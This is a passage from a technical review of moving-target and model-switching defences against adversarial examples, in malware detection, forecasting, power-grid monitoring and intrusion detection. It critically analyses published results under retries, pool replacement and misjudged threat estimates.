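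The query attacks in Rashid and Such's 2023 evaluation work without gradients. An attacker who has the models can run the same kind of search in private, without the 500-query limit. The attacker can also see exactly which models a change would fool, whereas a real query returns one label from one randomly drawn model. With the same rules on changes and the same number of submissions, a pool-aware attacker should do at least as well as the query attacks did. Nobody in this literature appears to have measured how much better such an attacker does.

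### Whether the randomness is needed

The boosted pools that ARC defeated came from a theoretical argument for randomisation. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot and colleagues (2020) start with any deterministic classifier, compute the best attack on it, and add a second classifier that does best against that attack. They prove that a suitable mixture of the two, with most of the weight on the first, has a lower adversarial risk than the first alone. The theorem assumes an attacker who is penalised more for larger changes. Most image benchmarks instead assume an attacker who can make any change up to a fixed limit without penalty.

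For a fixed limit, the two-model condition shows that the pool's apparent robust accuracy of 61.1% on CIFAR-10 was impossible. The second network had learned to resist changes made for the first, but an attacker could fool it on practically every image with changes made for the second network itself. With $\eta_2=1$, no mixture of two models can have a robust accuracy above 50% unless the first model exceeds 50% alone. The first network's robust accuracy was 45.7%, so the averaged attack must have missed successful changes. Any tester could make this check before designing a better attack, because it needs only the members' individual results.

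In their later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained pools that did benefit from switching. Their method, BARRE, trains each new network against attacks on the whole pool, including the new network itself. They measured robust accuracy with a version of ARC. On CIFAR-10, a pool of five small networks reached 47.4%, compared with 42.0% for one hardened network of the same design. Across three network designs and two datasets, BARRE pools gained 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points over a single hardened network. Pools of networks hardened separately from different random starting points gained 2.0 to 3.8 points, so much of the improvement did not depend on BARRE. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed both the defence and the attack, so an independent attack could lower these figures.

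Switching among models can beat every model in the pool and still do no better than letting them all vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general deterministic alternative, which fixes a number of random draws in advance and takes the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. With enough draws (the number grows with the logarithm of the size of the attacker's set of options), the fixed classifier's adversarial loss is, with high probability, closely related to that of the randomised one. The same input then always gets the same answer, which the paper describes as desirable for critical decisions.

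A vote with the same weights as the mixture is at most twice as vulnerable, and it may not be vulnerable at all. If every permitted change to an input fools the mixture less than half the time, the vote gets that input right. The vote can therefore fail only on inputs where the attacker's chance of success against the mixture is at least ½, and the share of such inputs is at most $2\eta(p)$.

With three models, a majority vote can do worse or better than switching at random. In the example with changes A, B and C, change B fools two of the three models, so it always defeats a simple majority vote, while the best mixture limits the attacker's success rate to ½. If each change fooled a different single model instead, the majority would always be right and uniform switching would fail a third of the time. Veto voting would catch every version in the first example, since no change fools all three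 models, but it would also raise more false alarms.

The strongest practical argument for switching is that it saves computation. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's comparison on CIFAR-10, pools of four networks, with one network answering each query, scored within about 0.1 percentage points of a leading deterministic ensemble of the same size and used a quarter of the computation per answer.

### Following whichever model answers

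Ahmed and colleagues used Ares, software that simulates a contest between an attacker and a defender, to study switching. In each round, the defender picks a network at random to classify an image. The attacker receives that network's gradient and takes one step of projected gradient descent. The game ends when the chosen network misclassifies the image, or after 20 rounds. The networks had three architectures, and some had ordinary training while others had adversarial training. The images came from CIFAR-10.

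For each pool, the table gives the average number of rounds before the attacker succeeded, counting only the games the attacker won out of 100.

| Pool | Rounds to success |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 2.2–2.4 |
| Three ordinary networks, different architectures | 4.6 |
| One ordinary and one hardened, same architecture | 5.5–5.8 |
| One hardened network | 8.1–8.5 |
| Two hardened networks, different architectures | 9.3–9.5 |
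| Three hardened networks, different architectures | 9.7 |

Adding two hardened networks to a hardened one delayed the attacker by less than two rounds, and the confidence intervals overlap. Adding an ordinary network to a hardened one made the defence worse, because the ordinary network usually failed first. The architecture made no noticeable difference. Ahmed and colleagues say in their introduction that the attacker generally always wins, although they report that the attacker found adversarial examples against the hardened networks "most of the time".

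This attacker knows less than a pool-aware one. It sees only the gradient of the model that has just answered and never optimises over the whole pool. It also needs to fool only one network once, so the results do not show whether the final image would have fooled the others. They do suggest that an attacker can make steady progress even when the gradient for each step comes from a different model.

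To explain this, Ahmed and colleagues propose that the networks have similar loss gradients, so a step that increases one network's loss also increases the next one's. They measured cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.97 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG11 network across every combination of ordinary and adversarial training. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two changes are in exactly the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

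The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Each experiment used a single image, chosen so that a particular side would win. The text describes a comparison of gradients, but the results caption describes a comparison of the accumulated changes to the image. Similarity was also high when the defender won (0.83 to 0.89, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 when the attacker won), so similar directions alone don't determine who wins.

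Ahmed and colleagues suggest training the networks to have more diverse gradients. This might work well against their own attacker, but Dbouk and Shanbhag had warned that such training can raise apparent robustness by exploiting the flaw in averaged attacks, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. A pool trained this way would need to be tested against an attack that counts the models actually fooled before any robustness could be credited to diversity.

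### Forecasting with a pool of altered copies

The same question arises for *MorphStrata* (Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), a defence for models that forecast quantities such as temperature or electricity use. *MorphStrata* adapts the Morphence design. It makes copies of a base model, adds random noise to one component of each copy (the attention layers, for example), and then trains the copies on adversarial examples. For each forecast, it draws several copies at random from a pool that stays fixed and averages their predictions.

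In the threat model of Bhardwaj and colleagues, an attacker must optimise "in expectation over the pool", which is the right test. But they report only that the attacks in their experiments maximise the forecasting error, not whether the attacks follow the gradients of the pool, one copy or the undefended base model. They also leave diversity under adaptive attacks to future work. Their results therefore don't establish robustness against an attacker who knows the pool.

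The most striking result comes from data on household appliances. The table gives the forecasting error (root mean square error, on data scaled from 0 to 1) under an iterative attack that may change each input by 0.1 or by 0.5:

| Model | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended base model | 0.306 | 3.865 |
| Pool with noise in all components | 0.0784 | 0.0788 |
| MorphStrata | 0.0781 | 0.0786 |

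Bhardwaj and colleagues report this as a 97.97% reduction in error at the larger limit. There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The older method of adding noise everywhere does almost exactly as well, so the new placement of the noise can't be responsible. Also, raising the attacker's limit fivefold barely changes the error of either pool. The copies could be very robust, but the same thing would happen if the attack followed the wrong model's gradients, or if the copies had learned to make much the same forecast whatever the input.

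Switching is unlikely to explain the improvement. Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculated a version of differential immunity, the relative gap in error between the copy an attack hurts most and the one it hurts least. In the worst case for each attack on the appliance data, MorphStrata's gap was between 0.9% and 2.2%. If all the copies do about equally well, it hardly matters which ones answer. The copies had adversarial training and the base model did not. The experiment did not include an adversarially trained model on its own, so training alone might account for most of the improvement.

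On weather data, MorphStrata did worse against a one-step attack than the undefended base model. At the larger limit, its error was 0.303, compared with 0.159 for the base model and 0.072 for the pool with noise everywhere. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the pools substantially outperform the base model in all conditions.

A pool-aware test would be easier to build for forecasting models than for classifiers. A forecast has no label that flips at a threshold, so the attacker wants to increase the average error over the pool, and following the gradient of that error doesn't create the mismatch that Dbouk and Shanbhag found. The tester would only have to compute that gradient on the trained copies and report the result beside the result for a single model with the same adversarial training.

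## What changes when the attacker can try again or the models are replaced?

If a defence draws a new model for every query, an attacker whose altered input fails can submit it again and hope for a different model. Replacing the models from time to time is meant to stop previously successful inputs from working. How much retries or replacements matter depends on how often the attacker needs to succeed.

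### Once, this time or every time

Let $p$ be the probability that one particular altered input evades the defence on a single submission, and suppose that every submission gets an independent draw. The attacker's chances then depend on the goal:

| The attacker needs to succeed | Example | Probability with $n$ submissions | $p=0.2$, $n=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once | Getting one malicious app into a store | $1-(1-p)^n$ | 89% |
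| On one given submission | Passing a check that nobody can repeat | $p$ | 20% |
| Every time | Staying hidden on a device that scans its files daily | $p^n$ | 0.00001% |

Choosing the model at random again for each attempt seriously hinders an attacker who must succeed every time, but only slightly hinders one who needs a single success.

Since $p$ describes a single input, a tester can't simply put an average evasion rate into these formulas. Suppose the average is 20%. If every input has $p=0.2$, ten attempts get 89% of them through at least once. If a fifth of the inputs fool every model and the rest fool none, ten attempts still get only 20% through. For the first goal, applying the formula to the average therefore gives an upper limit on the attacker's success rate.

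With enough attempts, an input will get through if it fools any model that has a non-zero chance of answering. In the earlier example of two models, each vulnerable on 50% of inputs, switching equally between them lowered the attacker's success rate on a single submission to 40%. A persistent attacker needs to fool only one of the two, which is possible for between 50% and 80% of inputs, depending on how much the models' weaknesses overlap. With either model alone, the success rate would have stayed at 50%. Against an attacker who can retry freely, a defence that draws a model afresh each time is never safer than the best model in its active pool.

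### When a second attempt is not a fresh draw

The defender can stop repeated submissions from being independent, but each method has a drawback. The percentages are again for $p=0.2$ and ten submissions of the same input.

| Rule | Attacker's chance | How the attacker gets another draw | Cost to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model for every query | 89% | Submits again | Retries are free |
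| One model per user | 20% | Opens another account | Each user faces a fixed target |
| One model per input | 20% | Changes an irrelevant feature | The rule must stay secret |
| Lockout after one failure | 20% | Opens another account | False alarms lock out legitimate users |

Assigning each user one fixed model loses much of the intended benefit of switching, because an attacker can run a long query attack against the model behind their account. Using ten accounts also brings the attacker's chance of success back to 89%.

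The defender could use a secret key and the input's feature list to choose which model answers, so that the same file always gets the same verdict. This would stop attackers from getting a different verdict by resubmitting the same file, but it would do little else. Malware authors can usually add harmless features without breaking a program, and each addition could change which model answers.

A stricter rule locks an account the first time the detector flags one of its apps, but this can also lock out honest developers. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of benign apps and its false alarms are independent, a developer who submits 20 benign apps has a 64% chance of being locked out. Locking the account at the third flag instead reduces that chance to about 7.5%, but raises the attacker's chance of success from 20% to 49%. Amich and Eshete reject refusing service to suspicious users for a similar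 reason. A defender can't reliably identify attackers from their queries, so many legitimate users would get no answer.

### Testing persistence

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the persistent attacker's advantage the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker in the paper resubmits the same input and needs to see only the label.

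They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the majority label. For every CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. This gave them the probability that a vote on that image is correct, which they raised to the power $N$ to get the probability that $N$ votes in a row are all correct. For comparison, they built a version that reuses the same noise, so it always gives the same answer for a given image.

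The randomised version's accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, while the fixed version's stayed level. The randomised version did worse at every vote size, including the 100 copies the defence's designers used. Lucas and colleagues describe no adversarial changes to the images in this test, so the errors seem to come from images that noise alone sometimes pushes into the wrong class. An attacker who also optimised the image would presumably cause more errors.

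The comparison covers only an attacker who needs to succeed once. An input that gets past the fixed version once will always get past it, so fixed noise makes the defence easier to beat for an attacker who needs to succeed every time.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness had been protecting such defences. They fixed the noise in three of them and repeated a gradient attack. Smoothing was equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once it took a vote over about five noisy copies of an image. A defence that cleans up noisy images with an energy-based model gave nearly identical results with either. DiffPure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model (the kind used to generate images), had a robust accuracy of 88% with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with a single fixed pattern.

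Most of the robustness therefore came from averaging or cleaning the images. But DiffPure's loss of 21 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that deterministic versions of truly robust defences are no less effective. Smoothing also loses its certificate, a mathematical guarantee of robustness, because the proof depends on fresh noise.

None of these defences switches models. The calculation for repeated attempts applies to any defence that makes a fresh random draw each time, but the second result may not apply to model switching. Fixing the noise in these defences leaves their averaging or cleaning in place, whereas fixing the draw in a model-switching defence leaves a single model, which an attacker who knows the candidate models can target directly. A vote among the same models would be a fairer deterministic comparison.

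Lucas and colleagues recommend testing a deterministic version of every randomised defence, partly because testers can check it by brute force. They searched a grid of points in a small slice of the space around each image and compared the results with a gradient attack. Against a deterministic defence already known to obscure its gradients, one run of the gradient attack succeeded on 63% of the images where any of their methods succeeded, while the grid search succeeded on 95%. Against an undefended model, the figures were 92% and 98%. A large gap between the two methods suggests that the defence is causing gradient attacks to miss its weaknesses.

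Repetition can also help an attacker who is still learning about a defence. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker submitted each exploratory input several times and discarded the inputs that got inconsistent answers. This increased the attack rate by 16.7% compared with an attacker who ignored the defence's randomness.

### How reliably a successful input works again

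Rashid and Such measured the repeat evasion rate by submitting each adversarial example 100 times and counting how often it evaded the defence. The table gives averages in per cent for their black-box attackers:

| Defence and attack | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StratDef, transfer attack | 95 | 53 | 65.4 |
| StratDef, query attack | 100 | 53.9 | 53.5 |
| All other defences, both attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |

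A successful example worked every time against three of the four switching defences: DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep. The query attack gave almost the same results with the training data.

These rates must describe only examples that have already worked, because a single fixed model could not average 100% if the calculation included examples that never fool it. StratDef can therefore have a repeat evasion rate of 65.4% on AndroZoo even though the transfer attack's evasion rate there was below 1%.

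On DREBIN, the high rates fit StratDef's heavy reliance on a single decision tree. On the other two datasets, switching made successful examples much less reliable. If every example had the average rate of 53%, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 0.2%, compared with 60% at a 95% rate. Even at 53%, an attacker who needed only one more success would have a 90% chance of getting it within three submissions.

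Examples could also differ widely without changing the average. If half of them always worked and the other half worked 6% of the time, the average would again be 53%, but about half the examples would succeed ten times in a row. For the transfer attack, StratDef's minimum values were 87%, 44% and 0% on the three datasets, so there was some variation, especially on AndroZoo.

### How Morphence builds and replaces its pool

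Morphence deals with reuse by replacing its models. Amich and Eshete copy a trained network $n$ times and add random noise to each copy's weights. They retrain each copy on its own set of rotated, shifted or otherwise transformed images. If a copy's accuracy is still too far below the original's, they start again with less noise. They then train $p_a$ of the copies on adversarial examples and leave the others as they are to preserve accuracy on ordinary images.

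Because the most confident copy always answers, resubmitting a failed input achieves nothing until the next replacement, but a successful one keeps working.

Amich and Eshete want to replace the pool as often as possible without running out of new ones. If a pool takes time $T_n$ to build, one answer takes time $T_q$ and $K$ pools are in stock, they set the query budget at

$$Q_{\max}=\left\lceil \frac{T_n}{K\,T_q}\right\rceil .$$

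Suppose that building a pool takes an hour, answering a query takes 10 milliseconds and five pools are in stock. The budget is then 72,000 queries. A service in constant use can't keep replacing pools even at that rate, because it uses up five in the time it takes to build one. As the stock shrinks to a single pool, the formula raises the budget to 360,000 queries. A defender who wants a much smaller budget needs faster training, more machines or fewer queries from users.

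The experiments used a budget of 1,000, chosen to fit 5,000 test images and five pools built in advance. Each pool had ten networks, of which five were adversarially trained for handwritten digits and eight or nine for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in per cent for Morphence and for a single adversarially trained network. For CIFAR-10, it uses the version of Morphence with nine adversarially trained networks.

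| Attack | Digits, single network | Digits, Morphence | CIFAR-10, single network | CIFAR-10, Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 99.0 | 75.4 | 82.7 |
| One gradient step | 42.4 | 71.4 | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| Search for the smallest effective change | 0.0 | 97.8 | 1.3 | 40.9 |
| Repeated queries | 59.4 | 97.8 | 59.1 | 62.8 |

The third row has the most impressive improvement, but it doesn't show how Morphence performs against a pool-aware attacker. Amich and Eshete describe the first two attacks as white-box because the attacker has full access to the base network. Morphence never uses that network to answer queries, so for Morphence these are transfer attacks. The single network scored near zero, which suggests that the attacks on it were computed using that same network.

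An attack that makes the smallest effective change moves an image just over the base network's boundary between two classes, and a retrained copy's boundary may be somewhere else. Against this attack, a pool of four copies kept about 91% accuracy on the digits even without adversarial training. The one-step attack transfers better, and Morphence gained only about two points against it on CIFAR-10. With eight adversarially trained networks instead of nine, Morphence did slightly worse than the single network.

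Retraining on transformed images made the copies only slightly more diverse. In CIFAR-10 pools without adversarial training, 95% of the one-step examples that fooled one copy also fooled another when all the copies were trained on the same images. Training the copies on differently transformed images reduced this to 86%.

To test the effect of replacing the models, Amich and Eshete ran the query attack on the first pool and submitted the resulting examples to the four later ones. About 87% of the digit examples that had fooled the first pool failed against later pools, compared with only 21% on CIFAR-10. An attacker could therefore expect about 79% of working CIFAR-10 images to still fool a replacement pool.

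*Morphence-2.0* (2022) also uses a moving pool but chooses the model differently. A detector flags inputs unlike the training data as suspected adversarial examples and sends them to robust models, while other inputs go to undefended, more accurate ones. Morphence-2.0 outperformed earlier defences against three white-box attacks and one black-box attack on the same two datasets. However, the design gives an attacker who knows the pool another way to succeed, because any adversarial example the detector misses will reach an undefended model.

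### Attacks that fit within one period

Replacing the models doesn't interrupt an attack that finishes before the replacement. Most of the query attacks that Rashid and Such ran needed fewer than 150 queries, while Morphence replaces its models after about 1,000 queries ($Q_{\max}$). If an attacker is the only user and starts at a random moment, the probability that a replacement interrupts an attack of $m$ queries is about $m/Q_{\max}$, or 15% for 150 queries. An attacker who knows when the last replacement happened can avoid the next one.

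Queries from other users make this harder for the attacker. If the attacker sends a tenth of all queries, the system will receive about 1,500 queries during 150 attempts, and the pool will change at least once. But changing the pool doesn't necessarily undo the attacker's progress. The black-box transfer attack could use about 1,500 queries to train its substitutes, and Rashid and Such found that it could still evade Morphence on SLEIPNIR after exceeding the budget.

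Replacement raises a further problem when the attacker knows the procedure that generates the pools. Amich and Eshete argue that an attacker who knows everything about their method would still struggle to reproduce the exact pool in use, because the noise is random. That is true, but the attacker may not need the exact pool. They can generate pools of their own and look for a change that fools as many as possible. If $G$ is the procedure and $S$ the set of permitted changes, the best chance against a new pool is

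$$p_G=\max_{\delta\in S}\;\Pr_{P\sim G}\left[\delta\text{ fools pool }P\right].$$

Replacing the pool can be seen as a slower form of switching, in which the candidate pool contains everything the procedure could produce and each draw lasts for a whole period. An attacker whose input fails can wait for the next pool and try again, so frequent replacement gives the attacker more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p_G$, the chance of at least one success over $k$ independent pools is $1-(1-p_G)^k$.

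Amich and Eshete did not test such an attack. Their CIFAR-10 result suggests it would work well, since most examples made for a single pool already fooled the other pools.

### A renewed pool in the power grid

Operators estimate the state of a power grid from thousands of measurements and check those measurements against the laws of physics. In a false data injection attack, an attacker alters the measurements consistently enough to pass this check. Operators can add a neural network to detect such attacks, but the attacker can then adjust the false data until they pass both tests.

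Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, adapt Morphence to this problem. They make ten noisy copies of a base network, retrain them on attacks of different sizes and give some of them adversarial training. The copies decide by majority vote, and the operator replaces them periodically. In a second version, the operator also changes the electrical reactance of some power lines, so that the attacker's knowledge of the grid becomes outdated.

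The table gives results for a simulated grid with 14 nodes:

| Defence | Adversarial attacks detected | Preparation time | Increase in operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool only, six copies adversarially trained | 94.2% | 3,832 seconds | None |
| Large change to the lines, one retrained network | Over 99% | 19 seconds | 1.6% |
| Small change to the lines, pool with one copy adversarially trained | Over 99% | 1,551 seconds | 0.1% |

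A large physical change to the lines and a single retrained network also detect more than 99% of these attacks, so that detection rate doesn't require a pool. The pool lowers operating cost by letting the operator make a smaller change.

The attacker in these tests never sees the old or renewed pool. Chen and colleagues say their attacker has full knowledge of the deployed networks, but they compute the test attacks on the base network. When the lines change, the attacker still has the old line settings and the old base network. The attacker also doesn't use the procedure for generating copies to build practice pools. Amich and Eshete replayed attacks against a series of pools, but no experiment here does so, and the results therefore don't isolate the effect of renewal.

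The comparison with other defences is also unequal. Chen and colleagues let the attacker keep probing the current parameters of four static defences, two of them adversarially trained, so those defences detected none of the adversarial attacks. Giving the attacker the same access to the pool's current networks would probably lower the pool's detection rate, although the physical changes might still protect the grid if the attacker didn't know the new line settings.

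An attacker who wants to mislead a grid operator for hours has to succeed repeatedly, and one alarm could expose the attack. But the same networks vote until the next renewal, so false data that pass once are likely to pass again under similar conditions. The chance of repeated success therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the pool-only version's 5.8% miss rate by itself for each new round of measurements.

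Renewal also takes time. For the largest simulated grid, with 118 nodes and a more realistic model of power flow, building ten copies and adversarially training one of them took about 94 minutes. Chen and colleagues suggest preparing each pool during the previous period and changing the line settings every few hours, based on earlier estimates of how long an attacker needs to learn new ones. Those estimates don't cover an attacker who obtains the new networks directly, for instance through an insider, and could use them until the next renewal.

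## What happens when the defence misjudges the threat?

An adaptive defence chooses its models based on an estimate of the threat, so a wrong estimate can lead it to use the wrong models. StratDef's main experiments did not test this, because Rashid and Such always used the strategy prepared for the attacker and attack intensity it faced. In deployment, a defender will sometimes misjudge the threat, and an attacker may be able to cause the error.

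### Four cases

On DREBIN, StratDef's best configuration used an adversarially trained random forest at low intensities and an adversarially trained decision tree from α = 0.3 upwards. The accuracy of these two models against the strong attacker, in per cent, shows what a wrong estimate would cost:

| Defender's estimate | No attacks (α = 0) | Only attacks (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low, so the forest answers | 97.2 | 33.8 |
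| High, so the tree answers | 90.3 | 52.6 |

If the defender expects attacks that never come, the error rate on ordinary programs rises from 2.8% to 9.7%, which harms legitimate users. If the defender expects no attacks but every query is adversarial, the attacker's success rate rises from 47.4% to 66.2%.

Between these extremes, using the wrong one of the two models costs roughly

$$|\,6.9-25.7\,\alpha\,|$$

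percentage points of accuracy. The cost is zero at an intensity of about 0.27 and small on either side, so an estimate can be quite inaccurate without doing much harm if the true intensity is near that threshold.

The defender can also be wrong about the type of attacker, and assuming a stronger one isn't always safer. If a defender had prepared for StratDef's strong attacker by using the tree but faced the "weak" one, the tree would have let through about twice as many altered apps as an adversarially trained forest.

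### One attacker among many users

Attack intensity, α, is the share of all queries that come from attackers. Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries a day and one capable attacker sends 500 of them, the most that Rashid and Such allowed in their query attacks. The intensity is then 0.5%. StratDef's strategies are set for intensities ten percentage points apart, so the nearest one is for α = 0, where the most accurate model answers every query.

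The attacker then faces a single fixed model, which on DREBIN is the forest. An attacker who knows the candidate models could guess which one is in use by comparing their accuracy on ordinary apps.

If all mistakes are equally bad, the forest is still the right choice, because the tree would make far more errors on the other 99,500 queries. But a missed attack may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it is $w$ times as harmful, the tree is better when

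$$w>\frac{6.9\,(1-\alpha)}{18.8\,\alpha}.$$

At an intensity of 0.5%, $w$ has to be at least 73, which is plausible for a store that screens apps for millions of phones. StratDef's game weights the two kinds of query only by how common they are, so a defender with such priorities would have to change the payoffs or deliberately overstate the intensity.

An attacker could also raise the estimate if the defender bases it on traffic. Raising this service's intensity to 0.3 would take about 43,000 adversarial queries, none of which would need to evade the detector. Legitimate users would then get the tree's predictions, with more than three times as many errors. Flooding could also help an attacker who already has an altered app that fools the tree but not the forest. Rashid and Such suggest basing the estimate on threat intelligence and situational awareness, which may be harder to manipulate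 than a count of suspicious queries but are unlikely to reveal one careful attacker.

### Choosing a defence for each input

A defence that assesses each input separately doesn't need to know the attack intensity. *DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to intrusion detection. It trains nine defences and a selector, a classifier that predicts which defence will do best on each network record. *SAGE*, its extended version, has ten defences and picks the most informative examples for training the selector.

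Both systems trained the selector on attacks of one strength (0.1) and tested it on weaker (0.01) and stronger (0.2 and 0.3) versions of the same attacks. DYNAMITE used six attack methods and SAGE nine. The table gives the macro F1 score, which averages F1 scores across all classes, so rare types of intrusion count as much as common ones. The last column shows SAGE's results when its selector's training left out three of the nine methods.

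| System and dataset | Random choice | Best fixed defence | Selector | Best choice in hindsight | Selector, three methods withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMITE, UNSW-NB15 | 61.6 | 69.6 | 77.5 | 79.2 | Not tested |
| DYNAMITE, WUSTL-IIoT | 49.9 | 58.5 | 66.7 | 75.2 | Not tested |
| SAGE, UNSW-NB15 | 64.2 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 93.4 | 79.5 |
| SAGE, WUSTL-IIoT | 43.3 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 83.3 | 57.8 |
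| SAGE, X-IIoTID | 59.8 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 95.9 | 80.9 |
| SAGE, Edge-IIoTset | 69.2 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 | 81.4 |

When only the strength varied, the selectors beat the best fixed defence by 2 to 9 points on every dataset. *SAGE* claims an average improvement of 201% in its abstract. That figure comes from the WUSTL-IIoT data, where the average score rose by only two points. The percentage is so large because it averages the relative gains for each attack, and the score against one attack, DeepFool, rose from 2.1 to 40.5. SAGE did worse than the fixed defence against five of the nine attacks on that dataset.

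SAGE also outperformed the fixed defence by 3 to 6 points on clean traffic, which matters for a system whose users are mostly legitimate.

Withholding attack methods from training removed much of the selector's lead. Average scores fell by only 1 to 6 points, but scores against the withheld attacks fell much further. On WUSTL-IIoT, the score against DeepFool fell from 36.2 to 1.0. On Edge-IIoTset, the score against CaFA, an attack designed for tabular data, fell from 70.5 to 31.1. A random choice of defence had scored 41.6 against CaFA in the main test, so a selector that misjudges an unfamiliar attack can do worse than choosing at random. The best fixed defence had scored 55.2, though its designers had CaFA in the training data when they chose it.

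Even the withheld-attack test may be too easy. As Chen and colleagues describe it, they made both the training and the test attacks by altering the same set of network records, so the selector may have seen a weaker or stronger version of many test inputs during training.

Neither paper describes an attack on the selector itself. If $g(x)$ is the defence that the selector chooses for input $x$, an attacker who knows the whole system looks for one change $\delta$ such that

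$$\text{defence } g(x+\delta)\ \text{ misclassifies }\ x+\delta .$$

The system chooses a defence without randomness, so this attacker can work out in advance which one it will use. An attacker who could steer the selector freely would send each input to whichever defence it fools, making the system at least as easy to evade as its weakest defence. In practice, the same change to an input has to mislead both the selector and the chosen defence, which may be hard, though the published results don't indicate how hard.

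### Learning from successful attacks

A defender can update its estimate of the threat as attacks happen. In *A Factored MDP Approach To Moving Target Defense With Dynamic Threat Modeling*, Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar do this for web applications and computer networks. Their defender plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each choice affects the situation for the next. "Factored" means that the model breaks each configuration into parts, such as the programming language and the database.

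The defender starts with a list of attacker types, including an "unknown" type, and the success rate $\mu_\tau$ of each type $\tau$. After every time step, the defender updates a score for each type:

$$n_\tau \leftarrow \frac{n_\tau}{\beta}+\mathbf{1}[\text{type }\tau\text{ has just succeeded}],\qquad \text{estimated share of }\tau\ \propto\ \frac{n_\tau}{\mu_\tau}.$$

The method keeps separate scores for each change of configuration. Dividing by the success rate corrects for skilled attackers succeeding more often per attempt. In the experiments, $\beta$ was 2, which halved the weight of old successes at every step, so the latest success counted for more than all the earlier ones combined.

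In a simulated web application with four configurations, the unknown type's share of attacks jumped from 15% to 90% for about a third of the run. The method earned an average reward 13% higher than the best of three alternatives and 56% higher than switching at random. In a simulated network of two nodes, where the unknown attacker struck one node, the gains ranged from 15% to 23%. The defence learned to take that node offline as much as possible.

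At each step, the simulation starts the reward at a constant 200 points and subtracts the damage and a penalty for switching. A different constant would change those percentages without changing the defence, so they don't measure how much damage the method prevented.

Bose and colleagues also simulated attackers who watched the defender's behaviour and chose whichever attack would do the most harm at each step. The gains over the alternatives were 15% to 52% for the web application and 12% to 26% for the network. None of these attackers would accept doing less damage now to mislead the defender later. An attacker who did might do well against an estimate that gives so much weight to the latest success.

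No method can rule out misjudging the threat in general. Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2023), in *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs*, explain the problem in terms of regret, the gap between what a defender earned and what the best single configuration would have earned. Ordinary regret assumes that the attacker would have made the same moves against that configuration, while policy regret accounts for how the attacker would have reacted to it. Against an attacker who responds to past moves, no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

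The proof in the 2024 paper uses an extreme attacker, who punishes the defender for ever if the first configuration was wrong. A real attacker may be much less vindictive, so learning could still be useful, but the theorem means that a defender has to rely on experiments with particular attackers.

The result is more encouraging while the attacker's behaviour is stable. If the estimated rewards are always within $\epsilon$ of the true ones, the average regret is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight the defender gives to the next step relative to the present one. This bound grows in proportion to the estimation error $\epsilon$.

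The method would be difficult to apply to malware detection because it learns only from successful attacks that the defender notices. When an altered app evades a classifier, the defender sees an ordinary "benign" verdict and may not discover the mistake for months, if ever.

### Watching the query stream

A detector that monitors queries can catch an attack before it succeeds. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) describes one for malware classifiers. It stores the latest 10,000 queries from all users, so an attacker can't evade it by opening several accounts. It calculates several scores for each new query, such as how closely the query resembles an earlier one and whether it has an unusual number of features. The most influential score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct normal inputs, which reconstructs unusual ones badly. A small model combines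 the scores, and if it detects an attack, the system returns "malware" without using the classifier.

When query attackers had the training data, MalProtect reduced their average evasion rate across six classifiers and defences from as much as 84% to 13% on AndroZoo, from 94% to 5% on SLEIPNIR and from 91% to 6% on DREBIN. It detected the attacks after about two to six queries.

StratDef was one of the six, but with its strategy fixed for the strong attacker at α = 1. Rashid and Such therefore tested MalProtect as a filter in front of StratDef, not as a source for its threat estimate. A defender could use it that way by counting alarms. If the detector catches a share $t$ of adversarial queries and wrongly flags a share $b$ of legitimate ones, the share of all queries flagged is

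$$f=\alpha t+(1-\alpha)b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{f-b}{t-b}.$$

The estimate $\hat\alpha$ fails in two situations. Suppose the defender believes that $t$ is 90% and $b$ is 2%. If half of all queries are adversarial but the attacker has learned to avoid detection, so that $t$ is really 20%, the estimate is about 10%, and StratDef would use the forest when it should use the tree. If the true intensity is instead 0.1%, a rise in false alarms from 2% to 2.5% changes the estimate by about six times as much as the whole attack does.

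The evidence on attackers who adapt to such detectors is mixed. Rashid and Such gave one attacker complete knowledge of MalProtect, and it changed fewer features at a time and removed some at each step to make its queries look normal and unlike each other. Evasion did not rise significantly, and sometimes fell because the attacker had removed features that were helping it evade. But they tested only one modified attack on one neural network, using only the Android datasets, and the attack did not search directly for inputs the detector would score low.

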